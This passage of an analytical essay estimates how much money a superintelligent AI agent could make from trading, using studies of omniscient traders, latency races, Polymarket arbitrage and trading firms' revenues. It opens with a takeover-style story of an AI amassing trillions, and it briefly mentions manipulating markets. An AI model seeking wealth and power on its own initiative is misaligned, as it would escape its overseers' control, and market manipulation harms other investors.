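Even if these limits hold, the agent could still get rich, mainly by means other than arbitrage. In *Potential Bottlenecks to Taking Over the World*, an AI called Pinky tells its owner that the stock market is "not that inefficient" and that they have little money to start with. It plans to rely mainly on selling its work, with trading in a supporting role. It expects to replace nearly all call centres, advertising and software companies, along with most of the media, and to have trillions of dollars at its disposal within a few years. The story is a thought experiment, and its author explicitly doubts its assumption that factors other than thinking would hold a powerful AI back.

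Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) cites the fortune of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified creator of Bitcoin. Nakamoto posted the currency's design on a cryptography forum and kept a large early store of it, which became worth billions of dollars when Bitcoin caught on. Alexander treats this as a lower limit on what a superintelligent programmer with internet access could do, since Nakamoto was only human.

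"Lower limit" seems too strong. Many people have launched currencies that failed, so Nakamoto's success may owe much to luck and timing. It also wasn't quick, because bitcoins were worth almost nothing at first. As far as anyone knows, Nakamoto has never sold the coins. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so the finite-pool argument applies to this fortune too. Still, the example shows that an inventor can create an asset worth billions, whereas an arbitrageur can only profit from mistakes in existing prices.

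Relative efficiency helps to explain why invention might pay better. People can often improve on a large company's decisions, even though it is hard to improve on the market's estimate of its share price. Arbital notes that a company's shares commonly rise as soon as it fires a bad chief executive or corrects another mistake that many investors had recognised for years. Those investors couldn't profit from correcting the mistake, so it persisted. An agent that ran the company, or started a competing one, could profit from making better decisions. It would need money to do this, and successful trades with a small account could supply the first few million dollars.

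How much the agent would gain from trading itself depends on several facts about which the two sides disagree:

- how much money small mispricings hold, and how quickly new ones appear;
- whether faster thinking and more copies would find trades that existing firms miss, or only help the agent compete for the same ones;
- how much of the movement in prices anyone could predict from the data that exist;
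- how far the agent's own orders would move prices, and so whether its growth would stall at $10 million or at $10 billion;
- whether other traders would copy the agent, stop trading with it or use similar AIs of their own;
- what AI traders have earned so far, and how well their results predict those of a far more capable agent.

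## How much money small mispricings hold

Kearns and colleagues worked out how much a trader who knew every future price, and so never made a losing trade, could have earned from very short trades in US shares. Nobody knows how well a superintelligent agent would forecast prices, but it couldn't forecast better than this trader, so their answer is a rough upper limit on what any AI trading in the same way could earn.

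### A trader who sees the future

They collected every message that traders exchanged with Nasdaq in 2008 about 19 heavily traded shares, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. They used these messages to rebuild each share's order book at any moment of the year, and let a simulated trader see how the book would change. The trader could buy or sell any number of shares with market orders, up to a hundred times a second. It had to reverse each trade, again with market orders, after a fixed holding period of between 10 milliseconds and 10 seconds. It always chose the direction and quantity that would earn the most, and did nothing if no trade would make money.

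In the Microsoft order book described earlier, for example, sellers were offering 1,000 shares at $24.069, 500 at $24.07 and 200 at $24.08. Suppose the trader knows that in ten seconds someone will bid $24.075 for 2,000 shares. It buys the first 1,500 shares, leaves the other 200, which cost more than the bid, and makes $8.50 by selling to the bidder. The best bid rises by 1.3 cents, but more than half of that only covers the spread.

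Over the year, the trader made $3.4 billion from the 19 stocks with a holding period of 10 seconds, about $120 million with one second, and only $62,000 with 10 milliseconds. Prices seldom move further than the spread in so short a time, so even a trader with perfect foresight usually had nothing worth buying. Five of the stocks supplied 73% of the profits, mainly because so many of their shares were on offer at any moment that the trader could buy in bulk. The trader made about twice as much in October 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, as in an average month.

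To cover the whole market, Kearns and colleagues first allowed for trading on other exchanges, which roughly doubled the profit from each stock. They then estimated profits for 6,279 US stocks from the number of times each stock's best quote changed during the year, which closely predicted profit. The totals were $21.3 billion for 10-second trades and about $21 million for 10-millisecond trades. The larger figure is about 0.04% of the roughly $52 trillion in US share trading that year. The smaller figure is less reliable, because the extrapolation multiplied the original result by about 340, compared with about six for the 10-second trades.

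Much of the $21.3 billion would have been unavailable to a real trader, even one that could predict prices perfectly. The simulated trader's orders never moved the price, and the shares it bought stayed on offer, so it could buy them again a hundredth of a second later. At the longest holding period, the simulation could in principle count the profit from a single price jump a thousand times.

The simulated trader also paid no fees. Kearns and colleagues put a large trader's fees at about 0.6 cents a share, or 1.2 cents for buying and selling. At that rate, the Microsoft trade would cost $18 in fees to earn $8.50. The trader bought and sold 195 billion shares to make its $3.4 billion, so fees would have come to $2.3 billion, about two thirds of the profit. It would have kept somewhat more by skipping the trades that didn't cover the fee. If fees took the same proportion across the whole market,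 about $7 billion of the $21.3 billion would remain, before any correction for price impact or repeated counting.

They think a real trader would do phenomenally well to catch even 10% of the opportunities, which would have brought in $2.1 billion in 2008. A superintelligent agent might catch more, so the 10% figure may not apply to it. Fees and the limited number of shares for sale are firmer limits, because they affect a perfect forecaster as much as a bad one. The year 2008 was also unusually good for fast traders, and preliminary results for 2009 were about half as high.

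Perfect foresight can make a Sharpe ratio almost meaningless. Kearns and colleagues cite a simulation in which a currency trader who knew the future reached a ratio above 5,000 by trading every ten seconds. According to Kelly's growth formula, that trader could turn one dollar into a billion in about a minute. Better forecasts can raise the ratio without limit, but a trader can still buy only as many shares as are for sale at the old price.

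### What the ceiling leaves out

The ceiling applies only to traders who use market orders and hold shares for ten seconds or less, but a superintelligent agent could use other kinds of orders or hold shares longer.

A superintelligent agent would probably gain most from holding positions for longer. The simulated trader's profit rose about 28-fold when the holding period went from one second to ten, and there is no reason to think it would stop rising there. Over months or years, perfect foresight would be worth an almost unlimited amount, which is why the study needed a maximum holding period. If an agent had opened positions worth $2 billion on each trading day of 2008, or about 1% of the value of US share trading, and had gained 1% on each after costs, it would have made about $5 billion. The profit from trades like these depends on how well the agent can forecast and how much it can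 trade without moving prices, and the omniscient-trader study sets no upper bound on either.

The agent could also act as a market maker, using limit orders to buy at the bid and sell at the ask. When both orders trade, it earns the spread instead of paying it. Kearns and colleagues list several estimates from around 2008 of what high-frequency firms earned. Those that include market making run from $8.5 billion to $25 billion a year, while one that covers only trading with market orders gives $1.5 billion to $3 billion. If these are roughly right, most of the money was in market making. The agent could also combine the two order types, buying immediately with a market order and then waiting for someone to accept its limit order to sell.

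Futures, exchange-traded funds and foreign shares would be fairly easy to add, since the agent would need little more than extra accounts and data. Kearns and colleagues expected futures and funds to raise their estimate without changing their conclusion. They also mention deliberately moving prices by causing excitement or panic. A superintelligent agent might be very good at this, but it is illegal in most markets, and other fast traders would profit from spotting the manipulation and reversing the price moves.

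### Races for stale prices

Some traders profit by reacting first to public news, which economists call latency arbitrage. For example, when S&P 500 futures jump in Chicago, funds that track the same index are briefly too cheap, and fast traders rush to buy them before the sellers can cancel their offers.

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) studied such races using the London Stock Exchange's full message records for 43 trading days in 2015. Unlike ordinary order book records, these include failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they show who lost a race as well as who won. The paper counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade on or cancel the same offer within a tiny fraction of a second, and some succeeded while others failed. It then compared the price in the race with the market price a short time later to measure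 how much winning was worth.

Traders raced each other an average of 537 times a day, or about once a minute, in the shares of each of Britain's 100 largest companies. The winner typically beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made about £2, although roughly a fifth of the races lost money. That comes to about 13.5 million races a year in these shares alone, worth about £27 million in total. These races are probably the closest thing researchers have measured in real markets to the huge number of tiny profits that people imagine an AI collecting.

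Aquilina and colleagues estimate the available profits across all UK share trading at about £60 million a year. The profits in their sample equalled 0.42 basis points of trading volume. Applying that rate to share trading worldwide gives $4.8 billion for 2018, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race between traders. Their central estimate for 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy, was about $7 billion.

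These global figures assume that London is typical, which may not be true of the United States, where the same shares trade on many more exchanges. They also leave out futures, bonds, currencies and options. According to earlier research that Aquilina and colleagues cite, just one arbitrage, between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the index, was worth about $75 million a year.

Even so, the estimate for the three largest US exchange groups in 2018 is about $2.7 billion, more than 100 times what a hypothetical trader with perfect foresight earned in 2008 by holding shares for 10 milliseconds. The years and methods differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the cost of selling. The hypothetical trader had to sell after exactly 10 milliseconds and pay the spread again. The winner of a real race can keep the shares and wait for a buyer, so it needs extreme speed only to buy.

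So the forum commenter probably guessed too low in saying that an AI with all of high-frequency trading to itself would make a billion or two a year, because these races are only one part of that business. But a few firms already win most of the races. In London, the top three won about 55% and the next three about 27%. An agent that won a tenth would do about as well as one of those next three firms.

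A trader with more money wouldn't make more from a race. *A limit order book model for latency arbitrage* (Cohen and Szpruch, 2011) illustrates this with a fast trader, Alice, who knows that a slower trader, Bob, is about to buy. She buys the shares he would have bought and immediately offers them to him at a higher price. Suppose sellers offer 1,000 shares for each cent of price from $10 upwards, and Bob wants 5,000. Alice pays an average of $10.025, sells to Bob at $10.05 and makes $125 without risk. She makes the same $125 whether she has $100,000 or $100 billion, because Bob wants only 5,000 shares.

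### Prediction markets and cryptocurrencies

Newer markets attract fewer professional traders, so their prices may contain larger mistakes. On Polymarket, a prediction market, users can buy "yes" shares, which pay $1 if a stated event happens, or "no" shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. Only one of the two will pay, so one share of each should cost $1 in total. A trader who can buy them for 55 and 40 cents is guaranteed a profit of five cents.

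The same reasoning works when a question has several possible answers. If only three candidates can win an election, and their "yes" shares cost 45, 40 and 25 cents, the prices add up to $1.10. The three matching "no" shares should then cost about $1.90. Two of them will pay $1 each, so a trader who buys all three makes about ten cents.

Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, looked for arbitrage profits in Polymarket questions that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. They went through 86 million bids, ignored those under $2 and grouped each account's trades within about an hour. If an account had bought a complete set of outcomes for less than the guaranteed payout, they counted the difference as profit. They applied a similar test to sales. They subtracted no trading fees because Polymarket charged none at the time.

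Of the $39.6 million total, about $10.6 million came from trades on a single "yes or no" question, and nearly all the rest came from trades across several answers to the same question. The most successful account made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions, or about $500 each.

Some of that profit was probably luck. A trader might have bought "yes" and waited half an hour before buying "no", risking a loss if the price moved the wrong way. The year also included a presidential election, when far more people than usual were betting. On the other hand, the total counts only the profit traders took. Saguillo and colleagues estimate that users captured about 1% of the potential profit in single-question markets on the US election, although they calculate that potential by assuming a trader could buy every existing share at the average price.

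A clever trader should have the greatest advantage in spotting logical links between different questions, such as who will win a state and by what margin. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, to examine 46,360 pairs of election questions. It marked 1,576 pairs as related, but only 13 remained after an automatic check and a manual review. Traders had made about $95,000 from those 13 pairs, and the opportunities in them averaged about $100. A superintelligent agent would make fewer mistakes than this model, but if the pairs in the study are typical, better reasoning about strict logical links would still have earned it very little. It could also use looser links, such as between a team's chances of winning a semi-final and of winning the final, though these bets carry some risk.

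Saguillo and colleagues call Polymarket arbitrage modest compared with arbitrage on decentralised exchanges, where people trade cryptocurrencies through programs on a blockchain, but they give no total for those exchanges. A blockchain program can carry out either all the steps of a trade or none of them, which removes the main risk of the currency triangle. On Binance, a conventional exchange, the three-coin trades that Nemmi and colleagues found were worth only about $5.4 million a year. Traders can also buy a coin on one exchange and sell it on another, but transfers take time, so they usually have to keep money and coins on both. This ties up more capital and exposes them to the failure of either exchange.

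### What the largest trading firms earn

Trading firms earn far more than any of these estimates for arbitrage. Jane Street, which trades on its own account and makes markets in many kinds of assets, had $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025. That was a Wall Street record and 11% more than JPMorgan, its nearest rival, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). Jane Street had only 3,500 employees. Hedgeweek, citing Reuters, reports about $12.3 billion for Hudson River Trading and $12.2 billion for Citadel Securities that year.

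Business was even better in the second quarter of 2026, during wild swings in AI shares and a war in Iran. Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility* reports that the firm made a net profit of $7.4 billion that quarter, more than the estimated value of all the world's latency-arbitrage races in 2020. Citadel Securities had revenue of $7.3 billion and net income of $3.3 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*.

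These firms place huge numbers of trades, and some of their revenue certainly comes from arbitrage, but much of it comes from other sources, so it is only partial evidence for the claim about AI. Market makers are paid for letting customers buy or sell immediately, and they risk a loss if the price moves before they can pass the shares on. Jane Street's 2025 results also benefited from rising valuations of its stakes in private companies, according to Bloomberg.

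In July 2026 Jane Street lost about $15 billion, its first monthly loss since 2016. It lost money on its stake in the hedge fund Situational Awareness and, Fortune (2026) reports, on bets on Asian shares. Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site, quotes an internal memo in which the firm said the losses came largely from the same trades that had done so well in the second quarter. A loss this large means that Jane Street wasn't collecting only riskless profits.

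*Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the firm's trading revenue for the first seven months of the year exceeded $40 billion. Since it lost $15 billion in July, it must have made more than $55 billion in the first six months. A very good trading organisation can therefore make tens of billions of dollars in a year, but it's unclear how much of Jane Street's revenue came from small mispricings because the firm doesn't publish a breakdown.

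Revenue also overstates what the owners keep. In the second quarter of 2026, Hudson River Trading kept about 65 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, and Citadel Securities kept about 45. Virtu, a smaller firm that earns 85% of its revenue from market making, kept only 24 cents (Chmiel, 2026, *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips*). An AI would need fewer highly paid staff, but it would still have to buy data and equipment and pay exchange fees and interest.

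### What one agent could take

The table shows how much an agent would make each year by taking all or a tenth of each pool, and how long it would then need to make $1 billion.

| Pool | All of it, per year | A tenth, per year | Time to $1 billion with all | Time to $1 billion with a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-coin trades on Binance (average over nearly six years) | $5.4 million | $0.5 million | 185 years | 1,850 years |
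| Omniscient trades in US shares, held for 10 milliseconds (2008) | $21 million | $2.1 million | 48 years | 480 years |
| Arbitrage that traders realised on Polymarket (2024–25) | $39.6 million | $4 million | 25 years | 250 years |
| Latency-arbitrage races in shares worldwide (2018) | $4.8 billion | $480 million | 2.5 months | 2 years |
| Omniscient trades in US shares, held for 10 seconds (2008, before fees) | $21.3 billion | $2.1 billion | 2.5 weeks | 6 months |
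| Revenue of Jane Street, Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities (2025) | $64 billion | $6.4 billion | 6 days | 2 months |

Adding up the rows would count some money twice, because race profits are part of what trading firms earn. Some rows are also more realistic than others, since traders actually made the money on Polymarket, but nobody could collect all of the omniscient trader's $21.3 billion. The times assume that the agent has the capital, accounts and equipment to take its share from the first day.

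On these figures, an agent could plausibly make a billion dollars quickly from small arbitrage profits, but a trillion is much less plausible. If it won a tenth of the world's races for stale prices, it would make a billion dollars in about two years without forecasting anything more than a few seconds ahead. If it won all of them, it would still need about two centuries to make a trillion. The total profit available is larger, because the estimate covers only shares, but even with ten times as much the agent would need about 20 years. To make much more than a few billion dollars a year, it would have to carry risk on a very large scale, as Jane Street does, or forecast prices over hours and days better than today's firms can.

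The most valuable pools of arbitrage profit are also the hardest to enter with little money. Wallstreetcn reported that Jane Street was arranging about $14.6 billion of new debt around the time of its July loss, mostly to replace existing borrowing. An agent that starts with $10,000 can't operate on that scale. Polymarket would be more useful to it, since capturing a tenth of the arbitrage profit there would earn it about $4 million in a year like 2024–25.

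## What faster thinking and more copies would add

An agent can be fast at receiving prices, reacting to them, or working out what news means. High-frequency traders compete mainly on the first two, where physics leaves little room for improvement. A superintelligent agent would have a bigger advantage in interpreting news, but that advantage is profitable only when prices take a while to adjust.

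### The distance between exchanges

However fast an agent thinks, it can't receive news faster than light could carry it. The main US futures exchange, CME, matches its orders in Aurora, near Chicago, about 1,180 km from the New Jersey data centres that handle nearly all trading on US stock exchanges. Borrill (2026), in *Engineered Simultaneity*, calculates that light takes 3.94 milliseconds to make the trip through a vacuum and 5.9 through glass fibre. An agent in New Jersey therefore can't learn of a jump in S&P 500 futures until at least 3.94 milliseconds after it happens.

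Trading firms have spent heavily to get close to this limit. According to media reports cited in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (2013), one fibre line between the Chicago and New York areas cost about $300 million. By then roughly 20 firms were building or running microwave links, which are faster than fibre, and about $5 million more could have brought the better links within 0.1 milliseconds of the time light takes to make the trip. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) reports that trades in New Jersey were already following price changes in Chicago almost as quickly as light could carry the information.

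A tenth of a millisecond is still 10 to 20 times the typical winning margin in the London races, so an agent that built a perfect link could win many races against a firm that lagged by that much. But its rivals could then build one too, and nobody could improve on it.

Because of distance, the agent also couldn't see every market at the same instant. Even the main New Jersey data centres are 27 to 56 km apart, so a price takes 90 to 186 microseconds to get from one to another. Copies of the agent in each building would briefly disagree about the best price in the country. Trading on such disagreements may earn surprisingly little. In 2015–16 the official feed of the best US share prices ran about 1.1 milliseconds behind the exchanges, while firms with direct feeds saw the same prices within tens of microseconds. Borrill cites an estimate by Bartlett and McCrary that traders gained only $14.4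 million from the difference, on $3.7 trillion of trading.

### Reacting in nanoseconds

Firms that rent space beside an exchange's computers get cables of equal length. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) therefore treats their network delays as identical, which leaves decision time as the main difference in speed between them.

Specialised chips have made that time very short. STAC (2024), which tests trading technology, measured a minimum of 13.9 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) between the last bit of incoming data and the first bit of the outgoing order. The test covers only receiving data and sending an order, with no real decision in between. Small neural networks, which can make simple forecasts, take longer. In STAC's tests on another chip, three of them produced 99% of their outputs within 2, 3 and 8 microseconds respectively.

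On Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, some traders start sending an order before they have fully processed the incoming data, a technique that Global Trading's *The need for speed* calls "speculative triggering". Industry sources told Global Trading that a change to Eurex's rules in April 2026 amounted to a ban on one version of it.

For some purposes, trading programs are already fast enough. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, found that CME sends at most one packet every 7.5 microseconds for its Nasdaq-100 futures. The trading system in the study updates its copy of the order book in about one microsecond, so it can keep up with single-update packets even when the market is very busy.

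Large AI models are far slower. Claude Fable 5.2 takes about seven seconds to start its answer at its lowest effort setting and about four minutes at its highest, according to *Anthropic*, Artificial Analysis' page of test results for Anthropic's models. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists small, much weaker models that start answering in 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

| Event | Time | Distance light travels in that time |
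|---|---|---|
| A trading chip receives data and starts sending an order | 13.9 nanoseconds | 4 metres |
| The winner of a typical London race beats the next trader | 5–10 microseconds | 1.5–3 km |
| A price travels from Aurora to New Jersey, at best | 3.94 milliseconds | 1,180 km |
| The quickest small language model starts its answer | 0.2 seconds | 60,000 km |
| Claude Fable 5.2 starts its answer at low effort | 7.1 seconds | 2.1 million km |
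| Claude Fable 5.2 starts its answer at maximum effort | 245 seconds | 73 million km, about halfway to the Sun |

Part of the wait comes from the internet and queues at the provider, so a lab that ran its own model beside an exchange would wait somewhat less. But even if Fable 5.2 were a thousand times faster, it would need seven milliseconds to respond at low effort, about a thousand times the typical winning margin.

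The agent could leave the trading to a small, fast program. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, suggests compressing a large model into a smaller one, or letting a fast program handle routine decisions and pass the difficult ones to a slower model. The agent could also make some decisions in advance. For example, before the government publishes inflation figures, it could decide what to buy or sell for each possible number and load those decisions onto a chip.

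The agent would need a fast program even to protect itself, because its own limit orders become outdated when news arrives. Borrill cites a study of British dark pools, which are private trading venues that don't display their orders. When trades there took place at outdated prices, high-frequency traders were on the profitable side at least 96% of the time.

Existing firms work this way too, though. Their engineers think slowly and spend months writing programs that react in microseconds. If the agent's program runs on the same chips at the end of an equally long cable, it will be about as fast as theirs, and it can't save much time on a step that already takes 14 nanoseconds. The agent might be better at choosing which price movements to react to, but that would be an advantage in forecasting, not speed.

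Competition also reduces the rewards for speed. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares the race for speed to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm has to pay to be faster because the others do. Something similar seems to have happened in the three-coin trades on Binance. Nemmi and colleagues found that the time between a trader's first and second orders has shrunk to barely more than a message takes to reach the exchange and come back, while the profit per trade has fallen.

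### Simple traders against clever ones

A small difference in speed can outweigh a better strategy. *Fools Rush In* (Hanifan and Cartlidge, 2019) simulated a market with equal numbers of two kinds of trading program. Adaptive-Aggressive estimates where the price will settle and adjusts how hard it bargains. Shaver just beats the best price in the order book by a penny, as long as that stays within its limit.

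When every program got the same number of turns, Adaptive-Aggressive earned more than Shaver, as it had in earlier research. But Adaptive-Aggressive took 9.5 microseconds to compute each move, while Shaver took 6.9. When Hanifan and Cartlidge gave the programs turns in proportion to their speed, Shaver earned significantly more. However, against very naive traders, who always offered the worst price they would accept, Shaver did better when it was slower, because it could see their offers before making its own.

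Adaptive-Aggressive isn't very sophisticated by today's standards, and the simulation contained no news to interpret. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a harder task, using second-by-second prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares from 5 August 2024, a day of turmoil in world markets. Whenever the gap between buying and selling prices exceeded 2%, the models decided whether to trade, and faster models got better prices.

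Intelligence mattered more here. The best model, a compressed one with 14 billion parameters, answered in 0.71 seconds and gained 26.5% over the day. The uncompressed version took 1.3 seconds and gained 17.2%. A model half its size answered in 0.39 seconds and lost 13%. Compressing the larger model further saved another 0.09 seconds but halved its profit because its decisions got worse.

A real trader couldn't expect such returns. The models competed only on their own response times, but Kang and colleagues note that other traders' orders close such price gaps within milliseconds. All the models would have been too slow to beat those traders.

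### How long a mispricing lasts

The value of speed depends on how quickly other traders correct the price. Suppose they remove half of a mispricing every h seconds. A trader who acts after t seconds then finds a fraction 2^(−t/h) of it left:

| Time taken to act | Half gone every second | Half gone every 10 minutes | Half gone every 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 milliseconds | 99.5% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
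| 7 seconds | 0.8% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 4 minutes | 0% | 76% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 0% | 1.6% | 87% |

If half the mispricing disappears every ten minutes, an agent that needs seven seconds gets nearly all of it, while a human who needs an hour gets almost nothing. But thinking a thousand times faster still would gain the agent less than one percentage point more. Faster thinking therefore helps a lot until the agent reaches a certain speed, which depends on the news, and adds very little after that.

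Today's models may already have passed that point for long documents. Epoch AI, a research group, measured how long several models take to start a one-word answer to a long prompt with reasoning switched off. Its results imply a wait of 1.3 to 3.9 seconds for a prompt of 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, which a person would need about five hours to read.

Deeper analysis takes longer, but customers can pay double for up to 2.5 times the speed, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. If half the mispricing disappears every ten minutes, cutting a four-minute analysis to about a minute and a half would leave 90% of the profit available instead of 76%. Other traders can buy the same service, so a superintelligent agent would have to rely on understanding the document better than they do.

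### Exchanges that slow traders down

Exchanges can also change their rules to make tiny differences in speed matter less. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short time, say a tenth of a second, and then fills them all at a single price. If someone is offering shares at $10.00 when a jump in the futures makes them worth $10.05, the first buyer to arrive on an ordinary exchange makes five cents a share. In a batch auction, all the fast traders arrive in time and have to outbid each other, so the price rises to about $10.05. Being 10 microseconds faster than a rival helps only if the news arrives so late in the batch that the faster trader can still get an order in and the rival can't, which happens about one time in 10,000.

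Most stock exchanges already hold auctions at the start and end of the day but trade continuously in between. Taiwan's exchange used batch auctions throughout the day until 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. In the United States, the exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which gives it time to update the prices of certain waiting orders before a fast trader can reach them. Hanifan and Cartlidge mention a third remedy, changing the sequence in which orders count as having arrived, and cite research on the currency market Refinitiv Matching.

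These remedies have drawbacks. *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) points out that batching makes everybody wait, and delaying fast connections to match the slowest makes the whole market as slow as its most distant participant. An exchange could instead sell priority to the highest bidder, which *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) studies on blockchains. A clever agent could bid well, but competition would probably force it to pay much of its profit to the exchange.

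Cohen and Szpruch consider a tax on trades. In the earlier example, Alice made $125 by trading ahead of Bob's order for 5,000 shares. A tax of 0.13% on both her purchase and her sale would wipe out that profit, so she would not trade ahead of him. At a much lower rate, she would still buy as many shares as before.

Changes like these would hurt an agent that relied on winning races, but could help one that forecasts prices minutes or days ahead. Borrill cites Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill's finding that eliminating the London races would reduce what investors pay to trade immediately by about 17%. With lower trading costs, the forecasting agent could profit from smaller mispricings.

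### Markets too small for an analyst

More copies would add little in a race to accept an outdated offer, because a hundred copies at the same exchange would all chase the same offer and at most one order would get each share. They would be more useful in markets that few people follow closely, such as the shares of tiny companies, obscure bonds and prediction-market questions about local elections. Bets spread across such markets would probably also be less likely to all lose at once than bets on large companies. Managing many copies needn't be a problem, since Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can already coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents.

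Professionals often neglect these markets because research costs more than it would earn. Suppose that reading a document costs C dollars and leads to a trade with probability p. If the trade is worth V dollars, with an edge e before trading costs k (both as shares of V), reading the document pays when

p × V × (e − k) > C

Suppose a model reads a document of 100,000 tokens and writes 5,000 tokens of analysis. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* gives that small model's price as $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, so each document costs 1.25 cents. Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million, or $1 per document. Assume that one document in 20 leads to a trade, with an edge of 20 basis points and trading costs of 10 basis points.

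| Reader | Cost per document | Smallest trade that breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.25 cents | $250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1 | $20,000 |
| Human analyst (two hours at $100 an hour) | $200 | $4 million |

In a market where the agent can trade only $10,000 without moving the price much, each trade earns $10, or 50 cents per document read. Using Haiku to read the documents would be profitable, but using Fable would lose 50 cents per document. The agent could use Haiku to screen the documents and send the most promising tenth to Fable. That would cost about 11 cents per document and still leave a profit, as long as Haiku didn't miss too many good trades.

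Many decisions need more than one reading. Artificial Analysis paid an average of $26.54 for each task in its main test of Fable 5.2 at maximum effort. At that price, a trade must be about $530,000 to break even. Using a large model to consider each high-frequency trade separately would also lose money, even if it were fast enough, because a typical London race is worth about £2 and a test task costs $3.10 even at Fable's lowest effort setting.

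If the agent found 10,000 of these small markets and made one $10,000 trade a month in each, holding it for a day, it would earn $1.2 million a year and spend about $30,000 on having Haiku read 2.4 million documents. About 2,400 human analysts could do the same reading, but they would cost $480 million. The agent would have fewer than 500 positions open on an average day, so it would need only about $5 million of capital and would earn roughly 25% a year on it.

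Mispricings may well be larger in neglected markets, though spreads are usually wider too. If the agent earned 1% per trade after trading costs instead of 0.1%, it would make $12 million a year, a return of about 250%. That would build up a small account quickly, but to make $1 billion a year from the same 10,000 markets, the agent would have to trade about $830,000 at a time. At a profit of 1%, a human analyst breaks even on trades of $400,000, so markets that could absorb $830,000 trades probably wouldn't be neglected.

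## How predictable prices are to a better mind

An agent that researches thousands of markets will find many apparent mispricings, some of them due to luck. In *The Statistical Limit of Arbitrage*, Da, Nagel and Xiu (2024) work out how well a trader can use past returns to tell the real mispricings from the lucky ones. In their model, even a trader using the best possible method can earn only a small part of what a trader who knew every mispricing could earn.

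### Real edges and lucky ones

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 shares are mispriced. If a trader buys the underpriced ones, sells the overpriced ones short and hedges against market-wide movements, each of the 50 offers a Sharpe ratio of 0.44. The trader doesn't know which 50 are mispriced and has five years of returns to find out. A Sharpe ratio measured over five years has a standard error of 1/√5, or about 0.45, which is about as large as the true value. If the trader bets on every share whose average return is more than two standard errors from zero, about 43 fairly priced shares will pass the test by luck, along with about eight of the mispriced ones.

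The bets on those 43 shares earn nothing on average but add risk. In a 2025 lecture, Xiu compared the problem to picking up coins when some are fake. "There are too many coins and not enough time," he said, according to Inquire Europe's *IN CASE YOU MISSED IT* (2025).

The model describes each share's monthly return above the riskless rate as

r = α + β(γ + v) + u

Here β is the share's exposure to market-wide influences, which pay an average reward γ and bring surprises v. The trader hedges all of that away. What remains is the share's edge, α, and u, the noise that affects only that company. If the noise has volatility σ, the share's own Sharpe ratio is s = α/σ. A trader who knew s for all N shares could combine them into a portfolio with a ratio of

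S* = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²)

In the example, this comes to 0.44 × √50, or 3.1. A trader who has to learn from past returns can do no better than

S_OPT = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_N²)

where e is the best possible estimate of s. To get it, the trader starts with the measured ratio m and corrects it for luck:

e = m + (1/T) × (slope of ln p at m)

T is the length of the history, and p(m) is how common each measured value m is among all the shares. Values near zero are the most common, so the slope is negative when m is positive and positive when m is negative. The correction therefore moves estimates towards zero, as it should, because the highest measured ratios are usually partly due to luck. With the numbers in the example, S_OPT is about 0.7. Twenty years of returns would raise it to about 1.6, but only if the same shares stayed mispriced in the same direction throughout.

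Da and colleagues prove this limit for markets with a very large number of shares. The limit applies to every strategy that relies on past returns and hedges market-wide risks, including any that a superintelligent agent might invent. It holds even if the trader knows the exact volatilities and market-wide influences.

### The gap in US share prices

They then tested several strategies on monthly returns of US shares from 1965 to 2020. Each month, they fitted the strategies to the previous five years of data and set new positions. They removed market-wide influences using 16 company traits, such as size and recent performance, and 11 industry groups. After this adjustment, 7.6% of the 12,734 shares with enough data had an average return more than two standard errors from zero, compared with about 4.6% expected from luck alone.

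The strategy designed to reach the theoretical limit had a Sharpe ratio of 0.82, and three methods that are more common had ratios between 0.62 and 0.70. One of the three bet only on edges that passed a strict test for false discoveries, and it held no shares in 284 of the 612 months. Most of the profits came between the late 1980s and the early 2000s, with little growth after 2005.

Perfect knowledge of the edges would have given an average ratio of about 4.8. The better-known figures are 3 with perfect knowledge and 0.5 in practice, which Chicago Booth Review's *Is There a Ceiling for Gains in Machine-Learned Arbitrage?* (2023) took from an earlier draft. In his 2025 lecture, Xiu put the two at 4.8 and about 0.7. Kelly's formula for optimal betting turns these ratios into growth rates, if the trader's orders cost nothing and don't move prices:

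| Sharpe ratio | What it represents | Growth in one year | Time from $1 million to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Achievable, 2023 draft | 13% | 55 years |
| 0.7 | Achievable, 2025 lecture | 28% | 28 years |
| 0.82 | Best strategy tested, 2024 version | 40% | 21 years |
| 3 | Perfect knowledge, 2023 draft | 90-fold | 18 months |
| 4.8 | Perfect knowledge, 2024 version | about 100,000-fold | 7 months |

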